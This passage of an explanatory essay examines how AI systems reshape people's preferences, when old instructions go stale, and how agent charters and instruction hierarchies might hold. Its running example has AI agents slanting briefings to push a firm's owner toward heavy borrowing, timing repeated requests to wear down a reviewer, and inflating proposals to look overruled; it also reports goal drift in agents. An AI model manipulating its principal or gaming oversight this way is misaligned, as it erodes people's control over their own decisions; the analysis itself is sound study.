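| Constrained real-time | Those he holds at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Those he holds now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
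| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unanimous improvement (which the paper calls ParetoUD) | Every set he could come to hold | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The final-reward objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because only the person's final wishes count. In Derek's case, it even rewards a trick in which the system keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so that he once again longs to be a poet when he gives his verdict.

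Some of these objectives resemble current training methods, though the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Training a recommendation system to maximize clicks over time is close to the real-time objective. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles the final-reward objective because the answers may already have flattered or misled the people judging them.

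A short horizon, like the myopic objective's, can make slow forms of influence impossible or unrewarding. But clickbait works immediately, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores the trust it loses later. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait but make other kinds of influence worthwhile. In the paper's constructed example, the system can't influence the person within one step and gains nothing by doing so over two to five steps. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps and stops being the best at sixteen. Designers would have trouble choosing a safe horizon for the freight firm without knowing which kinds of influence its agents might discover.

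These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designers know exactly how the person would judge every outcome in every cognitive state. Real designers know much less, but the examples suggest that knowing more about people's wishes wouldn't settle which wishes should count.

### The wishes a person would have had without the AI

The natural-shifts objective tries to separate the AI's influence from the changes that would have happened anyway. The designers first predict how the person's wishes would develop if the AI did nothing. The prediction gives a probability for each possible cognitive state at each step. The system then scores an action by averaging the judgments of those possible people, weighted by their probabilities:

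The objective is the sum of P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t and all cognitive states θ. At each step, it weights the reward under each cognitive state by the probability that the person would be in that state if the AI did nothing.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that, without the agents' influence, the freight firm's owner would by now have become comfortable with heavy borrowing. In that case she would rate the loan at 80 and keeping to the charter at 50. Otherwise she would rate them at 20 and 70. The loan's average rating is 38 and the charter's is 64, so the agents should keep to the charter. The loan would have the higher average only if the chance were above 62.5%. Her present enthusiasm for the loan doesn't affect the result, however strong the briefings have made it.

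This is an improvement on serving her initial wishes. She would presumably have heard about the supermarket contract from any manager, so under this objective the contract counts in favor of more debt, but the slant of the briefings doesn't. But the changes that would have happened without an AI aren't necessarily good. Diana would have stayed on the couch, and an owner left to herself might have grown careless. The objective also doesn't prevent all influence. Without an assistant, Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so an assistant that serves the wishes of that Derek pushes him into poetry. The constrained real-time objective prevents this by forbidding any policy that alters how the person's wishes develop. In the freight firm, that would rule out almost any briefing, honest or slanted.

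It also matters when the prediction starts. Suppose Bob has become a conspiracy theorist but would recover after one step if the system did nothing. A prediction made today therefore favors showing him one more conspiracy theory and then stopping. But a system that makes a new prediction every day, starting from Bob's current state, will find each time that he wants one more, and he will never recover. The owner's comparison should therefore start on the day of the handover. If the agents asked each Monday how her views would develop from that point without further briefings, they would treat the effects of all the earlier briefings as her own views.

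"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a firm that AI agents run, because if the agents did nothing, the trucks would stay in the yard. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline can be difficult to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence when the baseline is unclear. Kanwal and Tran would choose the baseline to suit the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be how a student's preferences would develop with a human tutor.

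The equivalent for the freight firm might be a competent human manager who reports to the owner from the same accounts. To estimate what she would want with such a manager, somebody could show the accounts to several owners of similar firms who have never read the briefings. If most of them would borrow three times annual earnings, about half of her move from two times to four probably reflects the facts. The estimate would be rough, because those owners didn't found her firm and may never have cared about an employee fund.

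### Acting only when every possible self agrees

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids choosing among a person's possible selves. It covers every cognitive state the person could reach under at least one of the system's policies. A policy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every one of those states. Among the acceptable policies, the system chooses one that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another.

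In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both would consider either career better than staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage either one. Unlike Pettigrew's weighted average, this test needs no common scale, because each self only compares the policy with inaction.

In the table below, three possible versions of the freight firm's owner rate some plans, and inaction, which here means carrying on under the charter, counts as zero:

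| Plan | When she wrote the charter | Today | After two more years of briefings | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance the existing debt at a lower rate | +10 | +10 | +10 | Yes |
| Buy three used trucks within the debt limit | +5 | +5 | −5 | No |
| Borrow four times earnings and end the fund | −40 | +20 | +50 | No |

The test blocks the large loan, as the owner who wrote the charter would have wanted. But it also blocks the used trucks, because two more years of briefings could convince her that small purchases waste money. That future owner may never exist, yet she has a veto merely because the agents could bring her about. The more ways a system has to change someone's mind, the more possible future selves must agree to an action, and the fewer actions the system may take.

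The result also depends on what counts as inaction when somebody first applies the test. If the owner has already closed the fund by then, inaction means leaving it closed, and her present opposition is enough to prevent it from reopening.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so the test would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, since inaction is the only acceptable policy for Bob and for Diana. They suggest that designers should ask whether to build a system at all when it has no clearly beneficial actions. That advice is sensible before a handover but little help to a firm that has to pay its drivers on Friday. The test is more useful for sorting decisions. The agents could refinance the debt without further checks, but the loan would need a judgment from someone outside the firm.

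### Setting limits on how wishes change

In the approach they call Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good. People form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, so a system that people use for years will affect what they want. They therefore propose to govern the way preferences change. An AI system would try to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

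- Inner coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should not strongly regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the person's factual errors worse.
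- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence is the most relevant to the freight firm. It adds up the gap between the person's actual and baseline preferences at every step and requires the total to stay within a budget. Suppose the owner's baseline preference is a constant debt limit of twice earnings, but the briefings raise the figure she favors by 0.1 each month. After nine months the gap is 0.9 and the monthly gaps add up to 4.5. If the budget is 5, the agents exceed it in the tenth month, when the total reaches 5.5. Someone who compared her views only with those of the month before would see a change of 0.1 each time and might never object.

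The details need work. Kanwal and Tran describe a second limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap at any one time. With a cap of 1, the owner could move from two to three times earnings in a single month without breaching it. The budget also compares average preferences across the possible outcomes, so briefings that were equally likely to make her much bolder or much more timid might use up none of it, even though either result would change her a great deal.

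Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. It is more useful alongside a strict influence budget, which limits how far the owner who gives the verdict can differ from who she would have been without the briefings. Epistemic integrity may be the easiest constraint for an outsider to check. An accountant could ask the owner every quarter how likely the firm is to miss a loan payment in a bad year, and compare her answer with an independent estimate. If her estimates became steadily more optimistic than the evidence supports, the briefings would be failing this constraint.

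The proposal is a sketch that leaves open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budgets should be. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. In such cases the system may need to change the person's preferences considerably.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rely more on judgment. They think a good assistant lets a person's values change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. When the person faces a hard choice, the assistant helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. By this standard, agents that hide the supermarket contract to protect the charter fail just as clearly as agents that oversell it to win the loan. The standard is much vaguer than a formula, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will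 have to decide what it requires. Developers already train models on human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they have at least one way to teach a standard that nobody can write down exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a fixed objective can work well enough in a narrow task such as planning delivery routes, where the system has little opportunity to change anyone's values.

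## When earlier instructions go stale

Even if the agents report the supermarket contract honestly, somebody has to decide whether the debt limit still applies now that the firm has signed the contract. An instruction is stale when people no longer have good reason to follow it because the facts, the circumstances, the author's values or the author have changed. Following a stale instruction can ruin what it was meant to protect. Albert Barnes's investment rules, for example, helped ruin his foundation's finances. But if the agents can set a clause aside just by calling it stale, the charter hardly restricts them.

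### Five ways a clause can lapse

The owner's debt limit could lapse in five ways, and each needs its own test:

| What has happened | Test | How it could happen to the debt limit |
|---|---|---|
| A factual assumption has failed | Would the author, with the same values, have written a different rule if she had known? | A ten-year contract makes income steadier than she assumed |
| A case has arisen that nobody foresaw | Would following the words defeat the reason for them? | A flood destroys the main depot, and the firm needs a loan until the insurer pays |
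| The author's values have changed for reasons of her own | Does the change come from something other than the organization, and does it last when she gets her information elsewhere? | Her children have grown up, and she is now willing to take bigger risks |
| Somebody else has taken the author's place | Who now holds the power she used when she wrote the rule? | Her daughter inherits the firm |
| A set term has ended | Has the date passed? | She wrote that the limit would last five years |

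A failed assumption is fairly easy to deal with if the owner wrote down how she calculated her limit. Suppose she expected loan payments to cost 15% of the debt each year, and thought that earnings might fall to 40% of their normal level in a bad year. The firm could then keep up payments on a debt of at most about 2.7 times normal earnings (40% divided by 15%). For safety, she set the limit at three-quarters of that, or two times normal earnings. If the supermarket contract would keep earnings at 70% of normal in a bad year, the same reasoning gives a limit of 3.5. Her old limit would then be too strict, but the contract wouldn't justify the agents' figure of four.

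After the flood, the clause could bankrupt the firm that she wrote it to protect, so the firm should get its temporary loan. (Courts apply a similar test before they redirect a charity's money under cy-près.) The same test can also extend a clause. If the agents lease two hundred trucks for ten years, the firm has to pay for the lease even in a bad year, just as it would have to repay a bank. The lease should therefore count toward the limit, even though it isn't a loan.

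Changed values are harder to assess. New facts can show that a larger debt is safe, but if the owner now cares less about safety than she used to, no fact will prove her right or wrong. Other people can only look at what caused the change. If the briefings caused it, her new wish is a reshaped one and doesn't make the limit stale.

The daughter never agreed to the limit and may drop it, but it should stay in force until she has considered it. Otherwise the agents could borrow as they liked in the weeks after her mother's death, when probably nobody would be watching them closely.

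### How long people's wishes last

Much of the evidence on how long wishes last comes from medicine, where researchers can ask people about the same treatments more than once. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies with enough data to calculate the share of wishes that stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of them. The reviewers did not try to produce a single estimate because the studies varied so much in the time between interviews and in how they defined stability.

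Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one, which may be mildly good news for a charter made up of limits. But hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients had steadier wishes than older people without a serious illness, probably because the patients already knew something about the situation they were deciding on. The owner had no such experience when she wrote her charter.

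Other findings are less reassuring. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2012) described a two-year study in which nearly half of the patients were inconsistent about the treatments they wanted. Some changed their minds although their health was stable, and having an advance directive made no difference. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and follow-up ranging from a single session to six years. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

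Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Murali and colleagues counted any patient who changed at least once, and among the better studies, each additional interview raised the share by about seven percentage points. Suppose patients answer the same yes-or-no question at seven interviews and have a 15% chance of switching from one interview to the next. By the end, 62% will have switched at least once, but some will have switched back, so only 44% will disagree with their first answer, and that lower figure is the one somebody needs when deciding whether to trust an old document.

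Murali and colleagues found no clear link between the length of follow-up and the share of patients who changed their goals, although 15 studies are too few to rule one out. In one study that asked patients only twice, six years apart, fewer than a quarter had changed their goals. Changes were more closely related to events and states of mind, such as a recent hospital stay, distress or a misunderstanding of the prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment. A clause's age alone is therefore a poor sign that it has gone stale.

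### Changes that people don't notice

People often fail to notice that their wishes have changed. Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked more than 400 adults over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became seriously ill. A year later, they asked again and tested how well the participants remembered their earlier answers. According to Scoop's *False memories and end-of-life treatment decisions*, about a third had changed their wishes, and in 75% of those cases they wrongly remembered having wanted the same thing all along. The people who would make decisions for them if they lost capacity had false memories even more often, in 86% of cases.

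These results make it harder to interpret surveys that simply ask people whether they have changed their minds. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed about 5,700 people in the Netherlands who had advance directives. Every eighteen months, for up to six years, participants reported whether they had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their views on the end of life. Each time, at least 96.8% of those who answered said their views had stayed the same or grown stronger, and at most 1.6% said their views had changed.

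These people relied on memory, but that can't easily explain the whole difference from the other studies. Even if they failed to notice three out of four changes, the true rate would be only about 6%. All the participants belonged to either a right-to-die society or a Christian patients' association, so they probably held unusually firm views.

The owner may therefore be sincere when she says she never cared much about the debt limit. Asking her husband or her old bookkeeper wouldn't be much safer, since their memories may have shifted along with her views. A record she made at the time is safer because it doesn't change. It should include her reasons, as Carter recommends for patients, because she could misremember those too.

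Before seeing the record, the owner should write down what limit she wants now and what limit she thinks she wanted at the handover. If her recollection is wrong, she learns that her view has changed without her noticing, and she can look for the cause.

### Applying an old wish to new facts

Even with a good record of a person's wishes, others may have to work out what she would have wanted in a situation she never considered. Relatives often have to do this for patients who have lost capacity, and in many countries they must use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

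Relatives are not very good at the factual part. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found them wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. That seems too harsh, since guessing on a yes-or-no question would make them wrong half the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing relatives' guesses with a predictor based on survey data about what demographically similar people usually want. Critics objected that it would treat the patient as a member of a group and ignore her own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend an alternative, the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a language model further trained on material from the patient's life, such as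 emails, health records and interviews. They want it to identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even when she might have chosen something else, so it should not rule out an injection just because she was terrified of needles.

Nobody has yet fully tested a P4 of this kind, but related work suggests what is possible. It includes the models in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), an experiment by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, and an early prototype described on the National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

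| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Predict whether people in a survey of 1,811 Swiss participants would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% correct, and better than the participants' partners |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4 sees 28 treatment choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients and predicts 20 more | About 70% correct |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Predict a person's moral choices from 20 examples | Language models gained little or nothing from the examples, while a small neural network trained on them reached 82%, or 76% when people could also be undecided |
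| NUS | Suggest treatments that fit the priorities a person has shown in practice scenarios | 86.7% agreement with participants |

An accuracy of 70% is roughly what relatives achieve, but it can sound more impressive than it is, because if 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 65% of the time. More data may not help much. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then leveled off. The Singapore prototype explains its suggestions, so if participants saw a suggestion before they answered, it may have persuaded some of them.

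Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a project at Stanford and Google DeepMind in which language models used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions as those people would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the models would get about 68% right, not 85%.

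### Objections to predicting a person's choices

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 has little to offer, however accurate it becomes. If the patient's records contain her views on the matter, other people can read them directly. If they don't, the model relies on what people in general tend to want, and the family can't tell that it has done so.

Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this view in messages and online posts. She had recently begun telling a close friend about her doubts, which she hid from her family. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that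 finds Alice's relevant statements and quotes them word for word, with dates and sources. Marchegiani acknowledges that this would expose more of her private life than a prediction would.

The dates matter even more in the owner's case. Earp and colleagues see it as an advantage that a P4 could learn from what a patient wrote in the past few weeks. But a model trained on the owner's recent messages would learn whatever she had picked up from the Monday briefings, so its builders would have to leave out everything she wrote after the handover. A search tool would at least let a reader see which of her statements came before the handover.

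But Marchegiani's choice between "unhelpful" and "unnecessary" is a little too simple. The owner's old files may say nothing about borrowing four times earnings but record fifty decisions about smaller loans. Together, those decisions could show how much risk she used to accept, even if no single one would settle the matter. *Who Gets the Kidney?* offers some support for this, since a small neural network learned enough from twenty choices to predict most of a person's other choices.

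Predictions are also hard to check. An unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction is right, and Earp and colleagues accept that a patient who recovers may answer differently from how she would have answered before. They suggest testing predictors on competent people who respond to hypothetical cases. The owner could take such a test before the handover. If she decided forty invented cases about loans and layoffs, an outsider could build the predictor from thirty and test it on the other ten.

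Even a predictor that passed this test wouldn't have the authority of the charter. Marchegiani discusses a critic, Annoni, who holds that respecting autonomy means acting on what people have decided, which is more than guessing their preferences correctly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that a model may predict what a person thought about her future but not what she would want once she was living in it. So a predictor might help someone apply the debt limit to leased trucks, but it couldn't show whether the owner has since come to value safety less.

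### Who may declare a clause stale

The freight firm's agents stand to gain a larger fleet if the debt limit lapses, and they also supply most of the evidence for letting it lapse. Most hospitals don't have this difficulty.

Selective briefings could distort even a careful review. Suppose interest rates have risen since she wrote the charter, raising yearly loan payments from 15% to 20% of the debt. Even with the supermarket contract, her original reasoning would now give a limit of about 2.6 times earnings, not 3.5. If the briefings focus on the contract, she may check her assumption about bad years carefully and still set the limit too high.

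The agents can also choose when to ask. Suppose an outside reviewer approves one unjustified request in ten. If the agents make such a request every month and the decisions are independent, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one within a year is 72%. With one request a year, it is 10%. A refusal should therefore stand for some time unless the agents can point to a specific new fact.

For these reasons, the agents should be able to report that a clause seems out of date but not decide that it is. Who should decide depends on what has happened. An accountant can judge whether a bad year would now cut earnings to 40% or 70% of normal, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the owner ought to accept. Only the owner can change how much risk she accepts, and the accountant can at most ask her to reconsider it away from the briefings. If the firm changes hands, a lawyer can confirm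 who the new owner is.

An unforeseen case may need a decision within days. The owner could name someone in advance to grant temporary exceptions, like the outsider who improves on a strict commitment in the 4/9 example. After a flood, that person could approve a six-month loan and leave any permanent change to the owner. Until someone with the authority decides, the agents should follow the clause.

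### The trouble with renewal

If the briefings have reshaped the owner's wishes, she will write the reshaped wishes into any new charter. Asking her to renew it regularly, which seems a natural way to keep it up to date, therefore leaves her in much the same position as Bob, who sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories whenever anyone checks.

Suppose the debt limit she favors rises by 0.1 a month, as in the example of the influence budget, and she renews the charter each year at her latest figure. The charter's limit then rises by 1.2 a year, from 2 to 5.6 after three years. Someone who compares her wishes only with the latest charter will never find a difference of more than 1.2, although the limit has almost tripled. She also dates and signs each new charter, so later readers may mistake a reshaped wish for her independent view. Keeping every old version shows how far the limit has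 moved, but not whether the change was justified.

The wording of the renewal question can also change the answer. In the randomized trial in *End-of-life preferences*, 84.1% of respondents chose comfort care in the ordinary version of the form, but 65.4% did when the form presented it as a refusal of treatment. Among people who completed the refusal form, a prompt to think about COVID-19 raised the share who chose life-prolonging care from 29.6% to 39.8%.

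The agents could easily produce both effects, even by accident. For example, they might brief the owner on a competitor's expansion and then immediately ask whether she wants to keep restricting the firm's growth. She can make this harder by writing the renewal question when she writes the charter and having someone outside the firm ask it. It would be better still to ask it in two forms. If she wants a limit of two when the question is about safety and a limit of four when it is about growth, she doesn't yet have a settled wish to record.

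### What the remedies can fix

Writing the assumptions beside each clause takes very little effort and is probably the most useful precaution. Next to the debt limit, the owner could note the 15% payments, the fall in earnings to 40% and the quarter she held back for safety. She could add that a good chance to buy trucks is no reason to raise the limit. An accountant could then update the first two figures, which are facts, without changing the third, which reflects her values. But nobody can list every assumption, and she may never have thought to write that she expected the briefings to be balanced. The agents might also satisfy a written condition in name only, for instance with a ten-year contract that the supermarket can cancel after one year.

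Expiry dates help with changes that people don't notice, and Garry and her colleagues recommend them for living wills. Many people need the reminder, since in each eighteen-month period of the Dutch study by van Wijmen and colleagues, between 29% and 36% of the right-to-die members had not discussed their directives with anyone. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that current evidence doesn't show how often people should review their recorded wishes, so it is less clear how long the term should be. Since patients' wishes seem to change more with events than with time, the owner could combine a fixed date with reviews after events such as a new lender or the loss of a major customer.

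She also has to decide what expires. If the debt limit ends on the set date, the agents gain by delaying the review. If their permission to take out new loans ends instead, they have a reason to get the review done, and the trucks can keep running in the meantime. But an expiry date doesn't correct a reshaped wish. If the agents prepare the review, frequent renewals may reshape her wishes further by giving them more chances to influence her.

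Outside fact-finding deals well with failed assumptions if the facts really come from outside. The accountant should get the contract from the supermarket and the loan terms from the bank, not from the agents' summaries, and the agents shouldn't be able to hire or dismiss the accountant. In the Barnes case, hardly anyone could argue against the trustees who wanted to change the terms. To avoid that problem, the owner could pay somebody to make the best case for keeping the clause. She would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

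Of these remedies, only a review away from the agents directly addresses reshaped wishes, but it also has the least evidence behind it. For two months, say, a human manager could report to her from the firm's accounts while the agents carried on under the existing charter. She would then answer the prepared question before rereading what she wrote at the handover. This is expensive, so she might reserve it for clauses that could ruin the firm or put many people out of work.

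If she returns to a limit close to her old one, the briefings had probably swayed her, and she can renew the clause. If she still wants to borrow four times earnings, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have learned something or the influence may last longer than two months. But by then she will have checked the facts with people who gain nothing from the loan and compared her present reasons with her earlier ones, so the old clause is no longer a good enough reason to refuse her.

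## A written charter as the baseline for an AI-run organization

If the freight firm's agents ran on OpenAI's models, the owner's order to borrow would probably override her charter without any review. OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow every applicable instruction unless it conflicts with "a higher-authority instruction or a later instruction at the same authority." The charter and the order to borrow both come from the owner, so the later one takes precedence.

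### How current rules rank old and new instructions

Timing decides which instruction prevails only when both have the same level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its own messages to the model, the instructions of the business that builds a product on it, the requests of the person using the product, and finally defaults that context alone can change. Whether the owner could lift the debt limit would therefore depend on where it was entered. If a software company set up the agents and included the limit in its own instructions, no later request from the owner could lift it, and the company would have the final say on her firm's debt. If she entered the limit herself as a user, her first contrary order would lift it. How carefully she had thought about the limit would make no difference in either case.

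The 2025 rules slightly soften the preference for later instructions. When it is unclear whether a new message changes the subject, the model should assume the earlier context still applies if that is plausible given how much time has passed. When a request seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, or looks like a mistake, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The agents might therefore question the loan once before taking it out.

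It also matters whether the owner states her new wish or only hints at it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, explains that explicit instructions outrank implicit ones at the same level, and only after that do later instructions outrank earlier ones. The latest version, from October 29, 2026, applies similar rules to a model's memories of a person. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference that the model has inferred can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and a single request doesn't count as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one. Under these rules, the agents could not treat the owner's envy of a competitor's growth as permission to raise the charter's debt limit, and one approved exception would not raise it for the next loan.

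OpenAI's 2025 rules for long tasks come closer to a charter. Before a model starts a task such as a software rollout, it and the user should agree on a clear scope that covers which steps it may take, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The model must keep strictly to that scope unless the user explicitly changes it, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope also applies to any agents the model delegates to, and it includes a timer, after which work stops until someone confirms a new scope. But it restrains only the model, and the owner could widen it with one sentence at the end of a Monday briefing. OpenAI recognizes part of this danger, since it warns that too many requests for confirmation could get users into the habit of approving everything.

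The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He also quotes a new passage on how far a model may look beyond a user's current instructions. It may consider how a user would respond to overlooked consequences or to more time for thought, and it may point out to someone about to send an angry email that they could regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide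 "as a decision the user has already made."

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on judgment than on ranked rules. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should look beyond a person's immediate request to their final goals and unstated standards. It should also respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. It may voice concerns, but should then do the work the way the user wants. The charter would be good evidence of the owner's final goals, but a loan for her own firm is clearly within her purview. Under either company's approach, the agents could remind her of the limit and ask whether she meant to break it, and would then most likely take out the loan.

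### An agent that questions the latest instruction

Michael Schrage's August 2026 working paper, *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, proposes a different default. It opens with a chief financial officer who approves seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, before an earnings call. Schrage asks whether her approvals reflect the priorities she had set for the quarter or only her wish for an empty queue.

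Schrage builds on Schelling's picture of a person as several selves who want different things at different times. He worries that even a perfectly loyal agent will serve the wrong one of its principal's selves, because it sides with whichever one is typing. Economists usually worry instead that an agent will serve its own interests.

His remedy is an agent charter, a set of standing instructions. The sample charter for a finance chief includes the sentence "You may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior," meaning superior to the commitments and limits she deliberately set earlier. If she asks for something that breaks a commitment, exceeds a threshold, materially changes the money at risk or contradicts the assumptions behind an earlier decision, the agent must raise the conflict. It shows her the old commitment, the proposed action, the evidence, and what it would cost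 to go ahead or reconsider.

For important decisions, the agent must ask her what has changed, not just ask her to confirm. She must name a changed assumption, success criterion, constraint or trade-off. If nothing has changed, the agent says so clearly. She can still reverse herself, and Schrage explicitly doesn't want perfect consistency with past decisions. The charter is meant to show her whether she is revising a decision or drifting away from it.

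In his main example, the finance chief has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal above 5% before accepting it. At 11 p.m. she tells it to push one through anyway. The agent logs that the renewal exceeded the threshold and that she asked for an override, but neither complies nor refuses.

Schrage doesn't say what happens to the renewal in the meantime. If the agent waits for her answer, her old rule delays her new order, and if the contract lapses at midnight, the delay amounts to a refusal. If the renewal goes through while the agent writes its log entry, the rule's only effect is a record of how far the new order departs from it.

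With a related device, which he calls Reflective Escrow, the agent finishes the work but holds the result until the person submits a revised request that reflects a changed understanding of the task. Merely rewording the request doesn't count. He would reserve this for consequential conflicts and let most actions go ahead.

Schrage argues that the earlier commitment, the charter, has authority because of the conditions under which its author wrote it. These include careful thought, an explicit commitment, distance from immediate temptation and a willingness to be judged by later results. Strotz gives a similar reason for trusting the woman's plans on day 0.

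### Commitment drift and net drift

Schrage would have the system store what the person committed to, what the AI proposed and what happened, and measure the gaps between them. Revision distance is how far the person moved from the AI's first proposal. Commitment drift is the gap between the plan on record and the outcome. Net drift is the gap between the AI's first proposal and the outcome. He also tracks how often the person changes nothing. A finance chief who revises one of seventeen recommendations defers to the AI about 94% of the time. This could mean that she trusts a well-tuned agent or that she has stopped paying attention.

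Applied to the freight firm's debt, in multiples of annual earnings and with the charter as the plan on record, the measures would look like this:

| What happens | Charter | First proposal | Her decision | Actual debt | Revision distance | Commitment drift | Net drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the charter | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She approves the proposal as it stands | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
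| She cuts the loan, but debt creeps back up | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The agents ask for six, and she cuts it to four | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A net drift of zero is a warning here, because the firm has ended up exactly where the agents first wanted it. Schrage designed the measure for the third case, in which the owner did deliberate but her decision did not affect the outcome.

In the last case, the agents can make the owner look firmly in charge by asking for more than they want. Her revision distance and net drift are the same as when she keeps to the charter, and only her commitment drift differs. Commitment drift is the only one of these measures that uses the charter, so it works only if nobody replaces the plan on record with her latest decision.

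Schrage reports no experiment. He borrows the vocabulary of game theory but leaves the formal modeling for later, and he describes the gaps as evidence, like a patient's heart rate, rather than as a diagnosis. He predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberation will report rising satisfaction and productivity while their revision distance falls toward zero and their commitment drift widens. If he is right, asking principals whether they are happy won't show whether they belong to this group.

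Requiring people to say what changed should work better against tiredness than against influence. The finance chief at 11 p.m. may have no answer, and noticing this could be enough to stop her. The freight firm's owner would have a good answer. She would say that the supermarket contract has made income steadier, because she has read this in the briefings every Monday. Schrage anticipates something similar, since he wants another agent to argue against the system's conclusions. That agent would help the owner only if it had sources other than the firm's agents.

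### Whether agents keep to early instructions

All of this assumes that agents can follow a charter for years, which experiments on older models gave reasons to doubt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six language models contradictory formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or in lower case, with one in the higher-ranking system message and the other in the user's message. The models often failed to prioritize the higher-ranking instruction, and they favored some kinds of formatting regardless of which message contained the instruction. Attributing an instruction to an expert or a majority influenced them more than its official rank did.

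Running a firm is very different from handling formatting conflicts in a single exchange. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to it by putting agents in a simulated trading job. Each agent received a goal at the start and then faced pressure toward competing goals. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but every model drifted to some extent.

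*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, which mostly did not drift even under deliberate pressure. But when the researchers started them partway through the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many drifted too. Models that were good at ranking instructions were not reliably better at resisting this. A freight firm will replace its AI models several times over the life of a charter, and each new model will inherit its predecessor's files. If those files contain a year of small unauthorized exceptions to the debt limit, the new agents may keep making them.

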